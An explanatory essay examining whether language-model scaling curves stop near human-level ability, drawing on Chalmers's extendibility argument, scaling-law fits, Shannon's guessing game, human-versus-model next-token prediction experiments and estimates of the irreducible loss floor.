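# Scaling curves and the question of a human-level ceiling on learned ability

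## The claim of a human-level ceiling and how a curve could test it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, get much of their ability from text that people wrote. Developers have improved them largely by scaling, which means building bigger models and training them on more text with more computation. Researchers can measure ability or prediction error at each size, plot it against the computation used, and fit a curve through the points. They plot similar curves for programs that play board games and systems that learn by trial and error.

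Some people expect such curves to level off near human ability, because a system taught by people has nothing better than people to learn from. If they are right, more computation will make human-level work faster and cheaper but do little to raise ability beyond that level. An argument from philosophy, older than today's language models, supports the opposite conclusion.

### Extendible methods

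In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) sets out premises for the idea that machines might design ever more intelligent machines, so that a doubter would have to say which one fails. "AI" means a system at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is about as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. Chalmers argues that there will be AI, that AI will soon lead to AI+, and that AI+ will soon lead to AI++. A ceiling at human level would make the second of these premises, which Chalmers calls the extension premise, false.

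The case for that step depends on how people build the first human-level system. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. If human-level AI comes from an extendible method, people will be able to extend the method, and the result will be AI+. Both consequences follow from the definition, so the argument depends mainly on the claim that human-level AI will come from an extendible method. Chalmers would also accept a slightly weaker claim, that the method may not be extendible itself but will soon help people find one that is.

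Biological reproduction and brain emulation fail the test. Reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but Chalmers notes that doing it better does not produce geniuses. Brain emulation means simulating a brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and past a certain point, improving the emulation only makes it more faithful to the brain. Chalmers thinks direct programming, artificial evolution and machine learning pass. His reason for including machine learning is that people will probably be able to improve the learning algorithm and extend the learning process. That reason leaves out what the system learns from.

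The computer scientist Toby Walsh quoted the same sentence and disputed it in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He observed that learning algorithms often "top out" on a task, after which no amount of tuning helps, and that the recent gains in deep learning had come largely from larger data sets and larger networks, not from networks improving their own algorithms. This counts more against self-improving machines than against extending the method, since using larger data sets and networks is one way to extend it. Walsh expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years and doubted only the runaway growth.

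Another critic, the AI researcher Drew McDermott, objected that no method extends without limit. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, answered that the step from AI to AI+ needs only "small finite extendibility". The amount of extension needed depends on where the system starts. By Chalmers's definitions, a system that starts level with the average person must pass the whole upper half of the human range to count as AI+.

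Chalmers considered two reasons AI might not surpass human intelligence. Humans might already be at a limit of possible intelligence, or at a local peak with no easy path upward. Alternatively, human skill at building intelligence might happen to stop at exactly the human level. Chalmers found neither very plausible, since it would be surprising if evolution had recently hit an upper bound. The doubt about language models doesn't depend on either possibility. Someone who holds it can accept that much greater intelligence is possible and that people might build it, and deny only that learning from people leads there.

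### The argument for a ceiling

The doubt fits into three steps:

1. The system gets its abilities by learning from what people have produced.
2. Learning of this kind levels off near the ability of the people who produced it.
3. So this route to more capable AI stops near human level.

The claim of a human-level ceiling circulates casually, and the forum post *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* traces it to small talk at a housewarming party. The essay *On the future of language models* gives a more careful version. It starts from the common view that nothing is special about human level, so an ability rising quickly towards it will probably keep rising past it. The essay argues that a model trained only to continue human text is an exception because it gets its human abilities by emulating human outputs. Its progress should therefore slow somewhere near "(peak) human performance".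 In Chalmers's terms, the essay groups language models not with machine learning but with brain emulation, where better copying only gets closer to the original.

Others reach the second step by different reasoning. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, describe an "abstraction barrier", where systems trained mainly on human ideas may recombine those ideas very well but never form new ones. They think it highly improbable that a modern model would reason its way to general relativity if its training text were just as large but contained only the science from before Newton. This is an intuition about a thought experiment, unsupported by measurement. *Flexible Swarm Learning May Outpace Foundation Models in Essential Tasks* (2025) claims, more narrowly but with more confidence, that when people supply the prior knowledge a system uses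 to go beyond its data, the system "can never surpass human expertise", because people must already know the features that matter. The paper allows that a system may find features for itself, but the system could not then be certain that they hold outside the training data.

A third argument concerns the supply of human data. *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* (Crouse, 2025) quotes David Silver and Richard Sutton, who research learning by trial and error, as writing that the knowledge available from human data in mathematics, coding and science is "rapidly approaching a limit". Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* compares human data to a reservoir that is empty above human level, but concludes that this would slow progress without stopping it.

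These reasons imply different ceilings. If the limit is copying, the ceiling is the quality of the copied work. If it is a shortage of new concepts, a system could surpass people in speed, memory and recombination but still fail to produce a new idea of the kind Newton had. If it is a shortage of data, progress would stop when the good data ran out, which could happen far from human level.

The first step of the argument describes only part of how developers now train these systems. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict a large body of text. Reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, rewards the model for successful outcomes, such as a program that passes its tests, and gives it no example to copy. According to Genewein and colleagues, the later stages, which often include reinforcement learning on synthetic tasks, have started to use as much computation as pretraining,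 or more. The forum post *Human, all too human* makes the same distinction between the two kinds of training, arguing that teaching a system everything people know might bring it to human level, but that going further takes exploration and feedback from reality.

The second step is partly an empirical matter. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways in which a model can outdo every source it learned from. The most sweeping form of the step, that a model can only interpolate between patterns it has seen, already has a counterexample. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) describes a task on which interpolation provably scores zero and a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, scored up to 100%. This shows that the architecture can do more than interpolate, but not that any given language model does.

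Even if both steps hold, the conclusion covers only one route. *On the future of language models* itself describes two ways to exceed human performance: further training towards a measured goal, and software that splits a problem across many calls to a model. Genewein and colleagues think a plateau at or near human level is unlikely, "at least" for large collectives of AI systems, which leaves open the possibility that a single system might stop there.

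### Loss, compute and scaling laws

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and at every position it gives a probability to each token that might come next. The loss, or cross-entropy, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.5, the loss for that token is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. In this example it is 2, which corresponds to a choice between two equally likely tokens.

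Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that developers use to train a model. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss or score to its size, its data or its training compute. For loss the usual form is a power law,

L(C) = E + a·C^(−k),

where C is training compute and a, k and E are constants that researchers fit to the measurements. E is the irreducible loss, or floor: what a perfect predictor would still pay because the text is partly unpredictable. The rest is reducible loss. Without the floor, the formula gives a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

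The exponent k is small. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) cites values between 0.07 and 0.35 across vision, language and audio tasks. Ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 15% when k is 0.07 and by about 55% when k is 0.35. In either case, cutting the remaining reducible loss by the same proportion takes another tenfold increase in compute.

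Rushing and Gomez-Lavin separate two claims that are often made together. The first is that loss on text kept out of training falls as a power law of compute. They call this claim falsifiable but "uninteresting" by itself. It would be refuted if measured loss stopped falling. The second is that new abilities appear as the loss falls. They find no test for this claim, because nobody states in advance which abilities will appear or when. A human-level ceiling is a claim about ability, so a loss curve is evidence about it only to the extent that someone can connect loss to ability.

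### Four shapes on a graph

Suppose researchers plot a score against training compute on a logarithmic axis and draw a horizontal line at the score of a human reference group. Four situations can look alike near that line. In the invented figures below, the reference group scores 100, and each column represents ten times the compute of the one before.

| Pattern | Start | ×10 | ×100 | ×1,000 | ×10,000 |
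|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymptote at human level | 80 | 90 | 95 | 97.5 | 98.8 |
| Bend at human level | 80 | 90 | 100 | 103 | 106 |
| Steady diminishing returns, no ceiling | 80 | 90 | 100 | 110 | 120 |
| Test that runs out of marks (top mark 105) | 80 | 90 | 100 | 104 | 105 |

After two measurements nobody could tell them apart.

An asymptote is a value that a curve approaches and never passes. With an asymptote at human level, the gap to the human line keeps shrinking, here by half each time, and the curve flattens as it nears the line from below. The three-step argument, taken strictly, predicts this shape. A single system clearly above the line refutes that prediction for that measure and that group of people. Confirming it is harder, because measurements that all lie well below the line often fit several different asymptotes about equally well. An asymptote far above or far below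 the human line gives no support to the idea that human teachers set the limit.

If the curve bends, it crosses the human level and keeps rising at a gentler slope. Each further gain then takes more resources, perhaps because the system has copied all it can and must learn the rest in some slower way. *On the future of language models* describes progress slowing, which is as consistent with a bend as with an asymptote.

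Steady diminishing returns are easy to mistake for either, mostly because of how people draw the graph. Each gain of ten points requires ten times as much compute as the last, so with compute on an ordinary axis the curve seems to flatten wherever the plot ends. On a logarithmic axis it is straight and crosses the human line without changing slope. Genewein and colleagues call progress slow if each equal gain in ability requires multiplying compute. They also estimate that effective compute, which counts better algorithms along with more and better chips, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, the system in the table would gain ten points a year for as long as the growth lasted.

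Shrinking gains do not show whether there is a ceiling. Walsh describes a machine whose every improvement is half the size of the one before. Its intelligence never more than doubles, because ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on never exceeds 1. But gains of ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on also shrink every time, and their sum grows without limit. The two patterns can be hard to tell apart from a handful of measurements. Walsh's example would also put the limit at twice the machine's starting intelligence, regardless of human ability.

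The last row of the table describes a test ceiling, the highest score that a test can record. The curve flattens there however able the system is. The ceiling is often just above the human line, because people wrote the questions and had to know the answers. One sign of a test ceiling is that systems of very different sizes get similar scores near the top. Another is that a harder test spreads the same systems out again.

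### Which humans, on which measure

The horizontal line for human level in such a graph has to represent the ability of a particular person or group. The range between Chalmers's AI and AI+ runs from the average person to the most intelligent, and a curve that stopped anywhere in that range would have stopped "at human level". Walsh raised the same difficulty about the point where runaway growth is supposed to begin, asking whether it is average intelligence or that of the smartest human ever. Genewein and colleagues use the median person for human-level AI. For superintelligence, they use tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. They specify the year because better tools and textbooks make people more capable, which raises the human threshold. Chalmers had likewise tied the baseline to current human standards.

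A claim of a ceiling also depends on the measure of ability. Chalmers concedes that the argument for an intelligence explosion can succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on a rescaled one, and Walsh points out that exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin describe a case in which language models' skill at arithmetic seemed to jump suddenly when researchers counted only fully correct answers, but the jump disappeared when they counted the wrong tokens in each answer.

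The choice of scale can also create or remove a bend at human level. It has less effect on a crossing, because a system that scores above a named group of people on a given test, under the same conditions, stays above them on any rescaling that keeps the scores in order. The philosopher Daniel Dennett doubted that people could devise any measure of intelligence that wasn't biased towards themselves. Chalmers replied that a human-centred measure still captures something people care about.

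Loss is precisely defined, but a loss curve has no human baseline until someone gives people the same prediction task and scores them the same way.

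## Next-word prediction: people placed on the loss curve

Language models are pretrained on one task, predicting the next token, so their loss on unseen text is the most direct measure of how well they have learned. People can attempt this task too.

### The straight line of 2020

The best-known loss curves came from OpenAI. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, then measured the loss on pages they had held back. Their models ranged from 768 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to 1.5 billion, and their training sets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. When they divided the compute well between model size and data, the loss followed

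L(C) = (C₀/C)^0.050,

where C₀ is a fitted constant. This is the usual power law with the floor E set to zero. It held over about eight orders of magnitude of compute, and Kaplan and colleagues saw "no signs of deviation from these trends on the upper end". They knew that the line had to flatten somewhere, because text is partly unpredictable, and they conjectured where the trend would end. But they saw no sign that their models were getting close to the lowest possible loss.

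The exponent is so small that ten times the compute cuts the loss by only 11%, since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. A model with a loss of 4 nats would go to 3.57, 3.18, 2.83 and 2.52 over four tenfold increases in compute. The reduction shrinks from 0.43 nats for the first increase to 0.31 for the last.

Each tenfold increase removes the same share of the whole remaining loss, so returns diminish without reaching a ceiling. The line on logarithmic axes has the same slope everywhere.

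The same graphs also support a much gloomier reading. Their axes extend just far enough for each line to run from corner to corner, which hides how shallow the slope is. On the compute graph, the loss falls from about 6 to 3 while compute grows a millionfold. If accuracy means the reciprocal of the loss, compute has to grow as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists rarely call a problem tractable when the compute it needs grows that fast, and better algorithms that reduce every model's compute by the same factor don't change the exponent. Developers kept scaling anyway, because they had a lot of room to spend more and because a small drop in loss might be worth a lot of money. This gloomier reading gives no reason to expect the relationship between compute and loss to change at human level.

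### Shannon's guessing game

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), the mathematician Claude Shannon described an experiment that could place people on the loss curve, though the curve did not yet exist. He wanted to measure the entropy of English, which is the uncertainty per character that would remain even for an ideal predictor. He measured it in bits, the unit of loss when logarithms are to base 2 (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Because English speakers know a great deal about which letters follow which, Shannon used a person as the predictor. The player saw the text so far and guessed the next character from 27 possibilities, the letters and the space, until the guess was right. In one passage of 102 characters, the player got 79 on the first guess and needed more than five guesses for only eight.

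The numbers of guesses set limits on the entropy. If qᵢ is the share of characters that the player gets on guess number i, and F is the uncertainty about the next character given the text before it, then

Σ i(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ F ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ.

If a player guessed 80% of characters on the first try and the rest on the second, F would be between 0.40 and 0.72 bits.

The upper limit is also a kind of score for the player. It is exactly the loss of a program that uses only the order of the player's guesses, always giving probability q₁ to the first guess, q₂ to the second and so on. A person who also knew when to be confident could do better.

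For the main experiment, Shannon took 100 passages from a biography of Thomas Jefferson and let the player consult letter-frequency tables and a dictionary. With 100 letters of context, the player guessed 80 of the 100 characters correctly on the first try, and the lower and upper limits came to 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. The lower limit strictly holds only for an ideal predictor, so 1.3 is the figure to use for people.

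Shannon's experiment had only one player, his wife, according to *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* (Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii, 2019), which also reviews later repeats. In 1978 Cover and King had players bet on the next character by dividing a stake among all 27 possible characters, which gives a probability for each and therefore a true loss. Twelve players scored between 1.29 and 1.90 bits per character, and two others, with a longer passage from another book, scored 1.26 and 1.30. The information theorist Kontoyiannis gives the method's estimate of the entropy as 1.25 to 1.35. Two players in a 1968 study by Jamison and Jamison scored 1.63 and 1.67, and in 1998 Moradi and colleagues measured values from 1.62 to 3.00 for eight people reading four different books.

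Ren and colleagues then ran Shannon's game online with 683 people, who made 172,954 predictions on sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. Under 20% of first guesses were right with no context, rising to nearly 80% with about 100 characters of context, close to Shannon's result. Subsets of 100 sessions gave estimates mostly between 1.12 and 1.47 bits, which tended to be too low because small samples miss rare surprises. Using all the sessions, they got about 1.41 bits. Their headline figure, 1.22, comes from the 1,000 sessions in which players needed the fewest guesses. Choosing sessions by score favours easy sentences and lucky runs as well as skilled players, so 1.22 probably overstates how well people predict.

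By then a language model called Transformer-XL had reached 1.08 bits per character on Wikipedia text in the same 27-character alphabet. Ren and colleagues took this as a sign that people may be unable to beat computers at the game, but noted that the comparison was uneven. The model used several hundred characters of context, while their estimate for people was based on at most 70. The model also gave explicit probabilities, which allow a tighter measurement than counts of guesses.

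### People against models on the same text

Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, compared people and language models more directly, using the same kind of text and the same tokens for both. For *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) built a website that showed players a random stretch of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. At each position, the player guessed the single most likely next token, then saw the correct one and continued. The 60 players were the laboratory's staff and advisers and members of a Facebook group. They earned $30 an hour and made 18,530 guesses in total.

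The players were right 29% of the time. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, was right 56% of the time on the same data. GPT-Neo-125M, an open model more than a thousand times smaller, did better than every player. Practice made little difference. Seven people guessed more than 500 tokens each, which took about five hours, and their accuracy stayed between 26% and 32%. Goldstein and colleagues had found a smaller gap on a podcast transcript, where 50 people's combined guesses were right 28% of the time and GPT-2's guesses were right 36% of the time.

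Shlegeris and colleagues checked two ways the contest might have been unfair. The models could have seen some of the test pages in training. But on a similar collection, GPT-Neo-125M scored 48.1% on text from its training set and 48.3% on text outside it, so memorised pages can't explain much of the gap. Tokenization was a bigger problem. Models break text into fragments that often don't match words, and the players had not studied how this works. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, 62% of the total, the gap shrank considerably. That filter also removes many rare names, which models predict better than people do, so tokenization may not account for all of the change.

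Accuracy on the first guess ignores how sure the predictor is, and models train to minimise loss. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so the second experiment worked them out from comparisons. Let h(x) be the probability that a person gives to token x after some text, and let y be the token that really came next. The person's loss depends on h(y), but a question about y alone would give away the answer. Since the probabilities of all tokens add up to one,

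1/h(y) = Σₓ h(x)/h(y),

and it is enough to know how likely each token seems compared with y. Suppose there were only three tokens, and a person thought the two wrong ones were half and a quarter as likely as the right one. The sum would be 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75, which makes h(y) about 0.57.

Computing the full sum would take 50,000 questions for each position, but most tokens are so unlikely that they add almost nothing. Shlegeris and colleagues therefore drew about ten rival tokens per text from GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. They divided each ratio by GPT-2 small's probability of proposing that rival, then averaged the results to estimate the sum.

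In each round, the player saw up to 120 tokens of text and two candidates for the next token, the real one and a machine's, and chose one of 11 probabilities from 1% to 99%. Players could have tried to spot the machine's token without thinking about the text. To prevent this, the scoring weighted rewards by GPT-2 small's probabilities, so players did best by reporting how likely the two tokens seemed relative to each other. Fifty-four people took part, and those who finished a set of questions supplied 1,640 comparisons.

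People came out with a higher perplexity than GPT-2 small, but the estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 120 positions in text and the loss varies a lot between tokens. The calculation assumes that all players share the same probabilities. Poor calibration, meaning confidence that doesn't match how often someone is right, also raises the measured perplexity, and some players found the scoring hard to follow. The 11 buttons didn't let anyone express more than 99% confidence. Models that had to answer with the same buttons still did better than people, though coarser buttons made their scores much worse. The small number of rivals per text biases the result the other way, making any predictor look better than it is.

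Calibration is part of predicting well, so it is fair to count it in a comparison of loss, but less fair to treat the result as a measure of what people know about English. However, people also did worse than the models in the first experiment, where they did not have to give probabilities.

These results contradict an earlier figure that put people ahead of GPT-3. A 2020 presentation by Steve Omohundro gave human perplexity as about 12, compared with 20.5 for GPT-3. Shlegeris and colleagues traced the 12 to a 2017 study by Shen and colleagues, in which people rated sentences from 0 (clearly inhuman) to 3 (clearly human) but made no predictions. Shen and colleagues fitted a cubic curve relating the ratings of several models' sentences to the models' perplexities, then extended it to the rating that human sentences received. The best of those models was a small network of an older type, so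 the curve had to extend far beyond the data. Even a perfect fit would have described how good human writing looks, not how well people predict. The two perplexities also came from different collections of text, though this mattered less.

### What reading times add

Guessing the next word is an unusual task for people, but most adults have practised reading for decades. Reading also involves prediction, since people read predictable words faster than surprising ones. Researchers can test how well a model's loss on each word, called the word's surprisal, accounts for the time people spend reading it.

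Oh and Linzen (2026) review this research in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*. In the earlier studies, models that predicted text better also matched readers better. From about 2022, newer models matched readers worse as they got better at prediction. Oh and Linzen show both trends in two datasets, one in which readers pressed a key to reveal each word of a text and one that recorded eye movements over newspaper editorials. Oh and Schuler found in 2023 that the match was best at about two billion training tokens.

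The words are more predictable to the newer models than to readers, which Oh and Linzen attribute mainly to memory. A typical English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta's Llama 3 was trained on up to 15 trillion. A large model predicts "Tupelo" after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", but many readers don't. Oh and Schuler found that proper names are much more predictable to models than to people, and that the difference grows with model size. When Škrjanec and Demberg (2026) trained models on biology and physics textbooks, some training brought the models closer to readers who knew the subject, but too much took them further away.

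Models also have almost perfect access to the current text. When a passage repeats, they give its words probabilities close to one the second time. People predict the repeated words less accurately, and their reading speeds up less than it would if they remembered the passage word for word.

Oh and Linzen call the evidence for the memory explanation observational and preliminary, and want controlled experiments. Reading times can't place people at an exact point on the loss curve, because they don't yield a loss. But they make it harder to attribute the whole gap between people and models to people's unfamiliarity with the prediction game. If readers silently predicted as well as large models do, the models' probabilities should account for reading times better as the models improve, but they account for reading times less well.

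### Where people fall on the curve

A rough conversion places people on the 2020 line. The text that Kaplan and colleagues used has about 4.2 characters per token, so Shannon's 1.3 bits per character becomes 3.8 nats per token, a perplexity of about 44. The more favorable estimate of 1.22 bits becomes 3.5 nats, a perplexity of about 35. The fitted line reaches those losses at roughly 0.001 and 0.003 petaflop/s-days. (One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second.) The texts and alphabets differ, and because compute varies as the inverse 20th power of the loss, a 10% error in the human figure would change the compute estimate by a factor of nearly seven. Even so, the estimates could be off by several factors of ten and still fall within the range that Kaplan and colleagues measured.

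The other evidence places people in the same region of the curve. GPT-Neo-125M, which beat all 60 players, is less than a tenth the size of the largest model on the 2020 line. Models best matched readers at two billion training tokens, which is also within the range of the 2020 study. Shlegeris and colleagues give the highest estimate of human ability. They think some people, with enough practice, might beat models as large as GPT-Neo-1.3B, but consider it very unlikely that even the best could beat substantially larger ones.

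Shlegeris and colleagues also tested the open models on the Pile, another large text collection. As the models grew from 125 million to 1.3 billion to 6 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 48% to 55% to 58%, and perplexity fell from about 29 to 18 to 12. The perplexities have wide margins of error, but they show no sign of a bend or stop near human level.

Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, report that the loss of very large models falls more slowly than a plain power law predicts, and that OpenAI added a constant to the formula to account for this. To explain the slowdown, they split the loss into three parts. "Error-entropy" depends only on where the right token comes in the model's ranking. The other two parts depend on the probabilities the model assigns to its ranks. Across 32 models, only error-entropy followed a power law reliably. It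 makes up nearly 90% of the loss in small models but less in large ones, so the parts that don't improve with size make up more of the loss as models grow.

Error-entropy has the same formula as Shannon's upper limit, with tokens instead of letters and a model's ranking instead of a player's guesses. So the guessing game measures the part of the loss that keeps falling most regularly.

The evidence that only error-entropy scales is weaker than the title suggests. Across all 32 models, a power law accounts for 86% of the variation in error-entropy on Wikipedia text and 84% of the variation in ordinary loss, both on logarithmic scales. The differences on the other two collections are also small, and in some model families the power law fits ordinary loss better. An irreducible floor on the loss would also produce a slowdown, with no need to invoke error-entropy. Under either explanation, the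 slowdown that Yan and colleagues describe occurs in very large models, whereas models had already surpassed people at a few hundred million parameters, or perhaps one or two billion. The slowdown is therefore not evidence for a limit set by human ability.

### Is predicting text the ability in question?

Someone who expects a human-level ceiling can accept these results and still object that nobody wants a machine just to predict tokens. They can also object that "human level" here means ordinary literate adults who are new to the task. The most practised of Redwood's players had spent about five hours on the game, whereas the professionals whom programs have beaten at Go had trained for years. Decades of competitive practice might improve human performance, though it would have to improve a lot to match GPT-3.

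People write more coherent text than GPT-2, even though GPT-2 predicts text better than they do. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one good continuation, while a predictor has to assign sensible probabilities to all the plausible ones. This requires knowing many details that don't affect whether a text makes sense, such as which of two equally good words an author prefers. A model can lower its loss a great deal by learning such details.

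The argument from copying could also hold even if models predict text better than people do. Suppose a teacher could predict every answer a pupil would give in an exam, including the mistakes. If the teacher wrote those predictions on an exam paper, it would get the pupil's mark. Similarly, a model with the lowest possible loss on human text would write as people do if it only continued that text.

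A teacher must know more than a pupil to foresee the pupil's mistakes. The forum post *quick thoughts on language models* makes a similar point about models: predicting a person's next word as well as possible requires modelling the thoughts behind it, so the best possible performance is far above human ability. The post adds that scaling current methods may not come close to this limit. A model's loss doesn't show whether it can use the knowledge it needs for prediction to give better answers than the people it learned from, because that depends on what it does besides predicting them.

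The second step of the argument for a ceiling, that learning from people levels off near their ability, is therefore false as a general rule. Models trained only on human text early on became better than people at predicting it, with no bend in the loss curve at that point. The step may still hold for the quality of a model's own work. But a loss curve is poor evidence for this, because a model that has only just matched people at prediction still writes worse than they do. If models' writing or reasoning did stall at human level, it would happen further down the curve, at a loss that cannot be determined from the guessing games.

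## The loss floor in fitted scaling laws

Loss curves passed the human level for next-word prediction without bending, but they can't go below the irreducible loss, or floor. To estimate the floor, researchers fit a formula to the losses of models they have trained and take one of its constants as the estimate. For English web text, the estimates range from under 0.4 to over 0.8 bits per character.

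### What the constant stands for

The most widely used formula has separate terms for model size and data:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and researchers choose the constants A, B, E, a and b to match measured losses. A/N^a is the loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the loss due to limited training text. Both shrink as N and D grow, so a model of unlimited size with unlimited text would have a loss of E. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a fixed compute budget forces a choice between a bigger model and more text.

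Researchers usually take E to be the entropy of the text. If p stands for the true probabilities of the next token, given the text so far, and q for the model's probabilities, then

average loss = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

H(p) is the entropy. KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and is zero only when they match. Suppose a story reports the toss of a fair coin. The lowest possible average loss on the word "heads" or "tails" is 0.693 nats. A model that assigns probability 0.8 to heads and 0.2 to tails has an average loss of 0.916 nats, and better training could remove only the 0.223 nats above the minimum.

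This identity holds for any model. But E comes from a fitted curve, and it equals the entropy only if the formula stays accurate as model size and data grow without limit. The entropy also depends on which collection of text is used and how much of the preceding text the predictor sees, so English has no single floor.

### Estimates from 2020 to 2026

Kaplan and colleagues fitted their lines without a floor, so their estimate of one was indirect. In their fits, the most efficient training increased the data with compute C only as C^0.27. The loss achievable with D tokens of data fell as D^(−0.095), or about C^(−0.026) at that rate of data growth. Their compute line fell faster, as C^(−0.050), so if extended far enough it would drop below the loss achievable with that data. The two lines crossed at about 1.7 nats per token and 10,000 petaflop/s-days. Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that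 a model at that point would have extracted all the reliable information in the text, but warned that small changes in the exponents could move the crossing point by a factor of ten either way.

Later that year Henighan and colleagues, also at OpenAI, added a floor, the irreducible loss, to the formula in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020). They separated it from the reducible loss for images, video and mathematical problems. For images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, models with a billion parameters had almost no reducible loss left. Because these measurements nearly reach the floor, it is easier to estimate than the floor for text, where researchers have to extrapolate.

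In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula with a loss floor of 1.69 nats per token. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. The formula is known as the Chinchilla law, after the model they built with its help. Its floor is close to 1.7, where the two lines from 2020 cross, but this is probably a coincidence. They found that model size and data should grow at the same rate, so that data grows as about C^0.5, where C is compute. With that much data, the two lines would have nearly the same slope, which makes the argument for a crossing at 1.7 much weaker.

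Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the law in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They recovered the data from a published scatter plot, reading each model's size and compute from the position of its point and its loss, to within about 0.01, from the colour. Using 240 points, they got a floor of 1.82 with a standard error of 0.03, about four standard errors above the original value. Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed that the main cause of the difference was their own code, which averaged the errors over training runs instead of adding them up and so made the fitting program stop too early.

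The 0.12-nat change is small relative to a floor of 1.8 nats but large relative to the reducible loss. For Chinchilla itself, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the original constants give a reducible loss of 0.23 nats and the corrected ones give 0.16, which cuts the estimated room for improvement by almost a third.

In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) estimated a floor for web pages collected in August 2026, which the models they tested were unlikely to have seen. They used the same floor for several families of public models, since it is the entropy of the text and doesn't depend on the model. Their central value is 0.317 nats per byte, with a range from 0.260 to 0.334, and they call this uncertainty their most important limitation. The 9.7-billion-parameter models in one family, Delphi, had an average loss of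 0.446 on these pages, so their reducible loss could be anything from 0.11 to 0.19.

De Giuli (2026), in *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model*, extrapolated how the loss of a fixed model falls as it sees more of the preceding text. For four models with one to eight billion parameters, the limits on C4, a collection of web pages, were between 0.71 and 0.84 bits per character. These limits include any loss caused by the models' own size and training. The two highest, for Llama and Qwen models, are probably inflated further because both models were still improving at the longest contexts, where the fitted curves had begun to flatten.

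The table gives the estimates in the same unit. The conversion uses one byte per character, which is nearly true for English, and an average of 4.2 characters per token, as in the 2020 study.

| Estimate | Text | As published | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, conjecture | Web pages linked from Reddit | 1.7 nats per token | 0.58 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | DeepMind's mixed collection | 1.69 nats per token | 0.58 |
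| Besiroglu and colleagues | The same | 1.82 nats per token | 0.62 |
| Ravanbakhsh and colleagues | Web pages, August 2026 | 0.317 nats per byte | 0.46 (0.38–0.48) |
| De Giuli, four models | C4 web pages | 0.71–0.84 bits per character | 0.71–0.84 |
| De Giuli, one model | Wikipedia | 0.69 bits per character | 0.69 |
| De Giuli, the same model | Poetry | 1.20 bits per character | 1.20 |

The estimated limit depends at least as much on the choice of text as on the method. A single model's limit is 0.69 on Wikipedia and 1.20 on poetry, a wider gap than between the highest and lowest estimates for web pages. The loss of the 9.7-billion-parameter Delphi models converts to 0.64 bits per character, below all four of De Giuli's limits for web text. The comparison is rough because the pages differ, but it fits the view that those limits are properties of the models and not of the language.

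### Two formulas for the same code

Every fitted floor depends on the formula. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, give the clearest demonstration, because they fitted two formulas to the same training runs. They trained 117 models on public computer code, with 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters and 2 to 128 billion tokens, and measured the loss on a private codebase. The Chinchilla law came out as

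L(N, D) = 0.2193 + 534.4/N^0.4853 + 76.07/D^0.2983.

The other formula, called the Farseer law, allows the benefit of extra data to change with the size of the model:

L(N, D) = exp(−0.0047·N^0.239 − 0.8188) + g(N)·D^(−h(N)),

where g and h are further fitted functions of N. The mean error was 1.03% for the Chinchilla law and 0.82% for the Farseer law, so they describe the 117 runs almost equally well. But the Chinchilla law has a floor of 0.2193, while the Farseer law has practically none. Its limit is about 0.0000008.

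The first term of the Farseer law depends only on size. It gives the loss that a model of that size would still have after training on unlimited data:

| Parameters | Size term in the Farseer law |
|---|---|
| 0.2 billion | 0.28 |
| 3.8 billion | 0.18 |
| 100 billion | 0.06 |
| 1 trillion | 0.014 |

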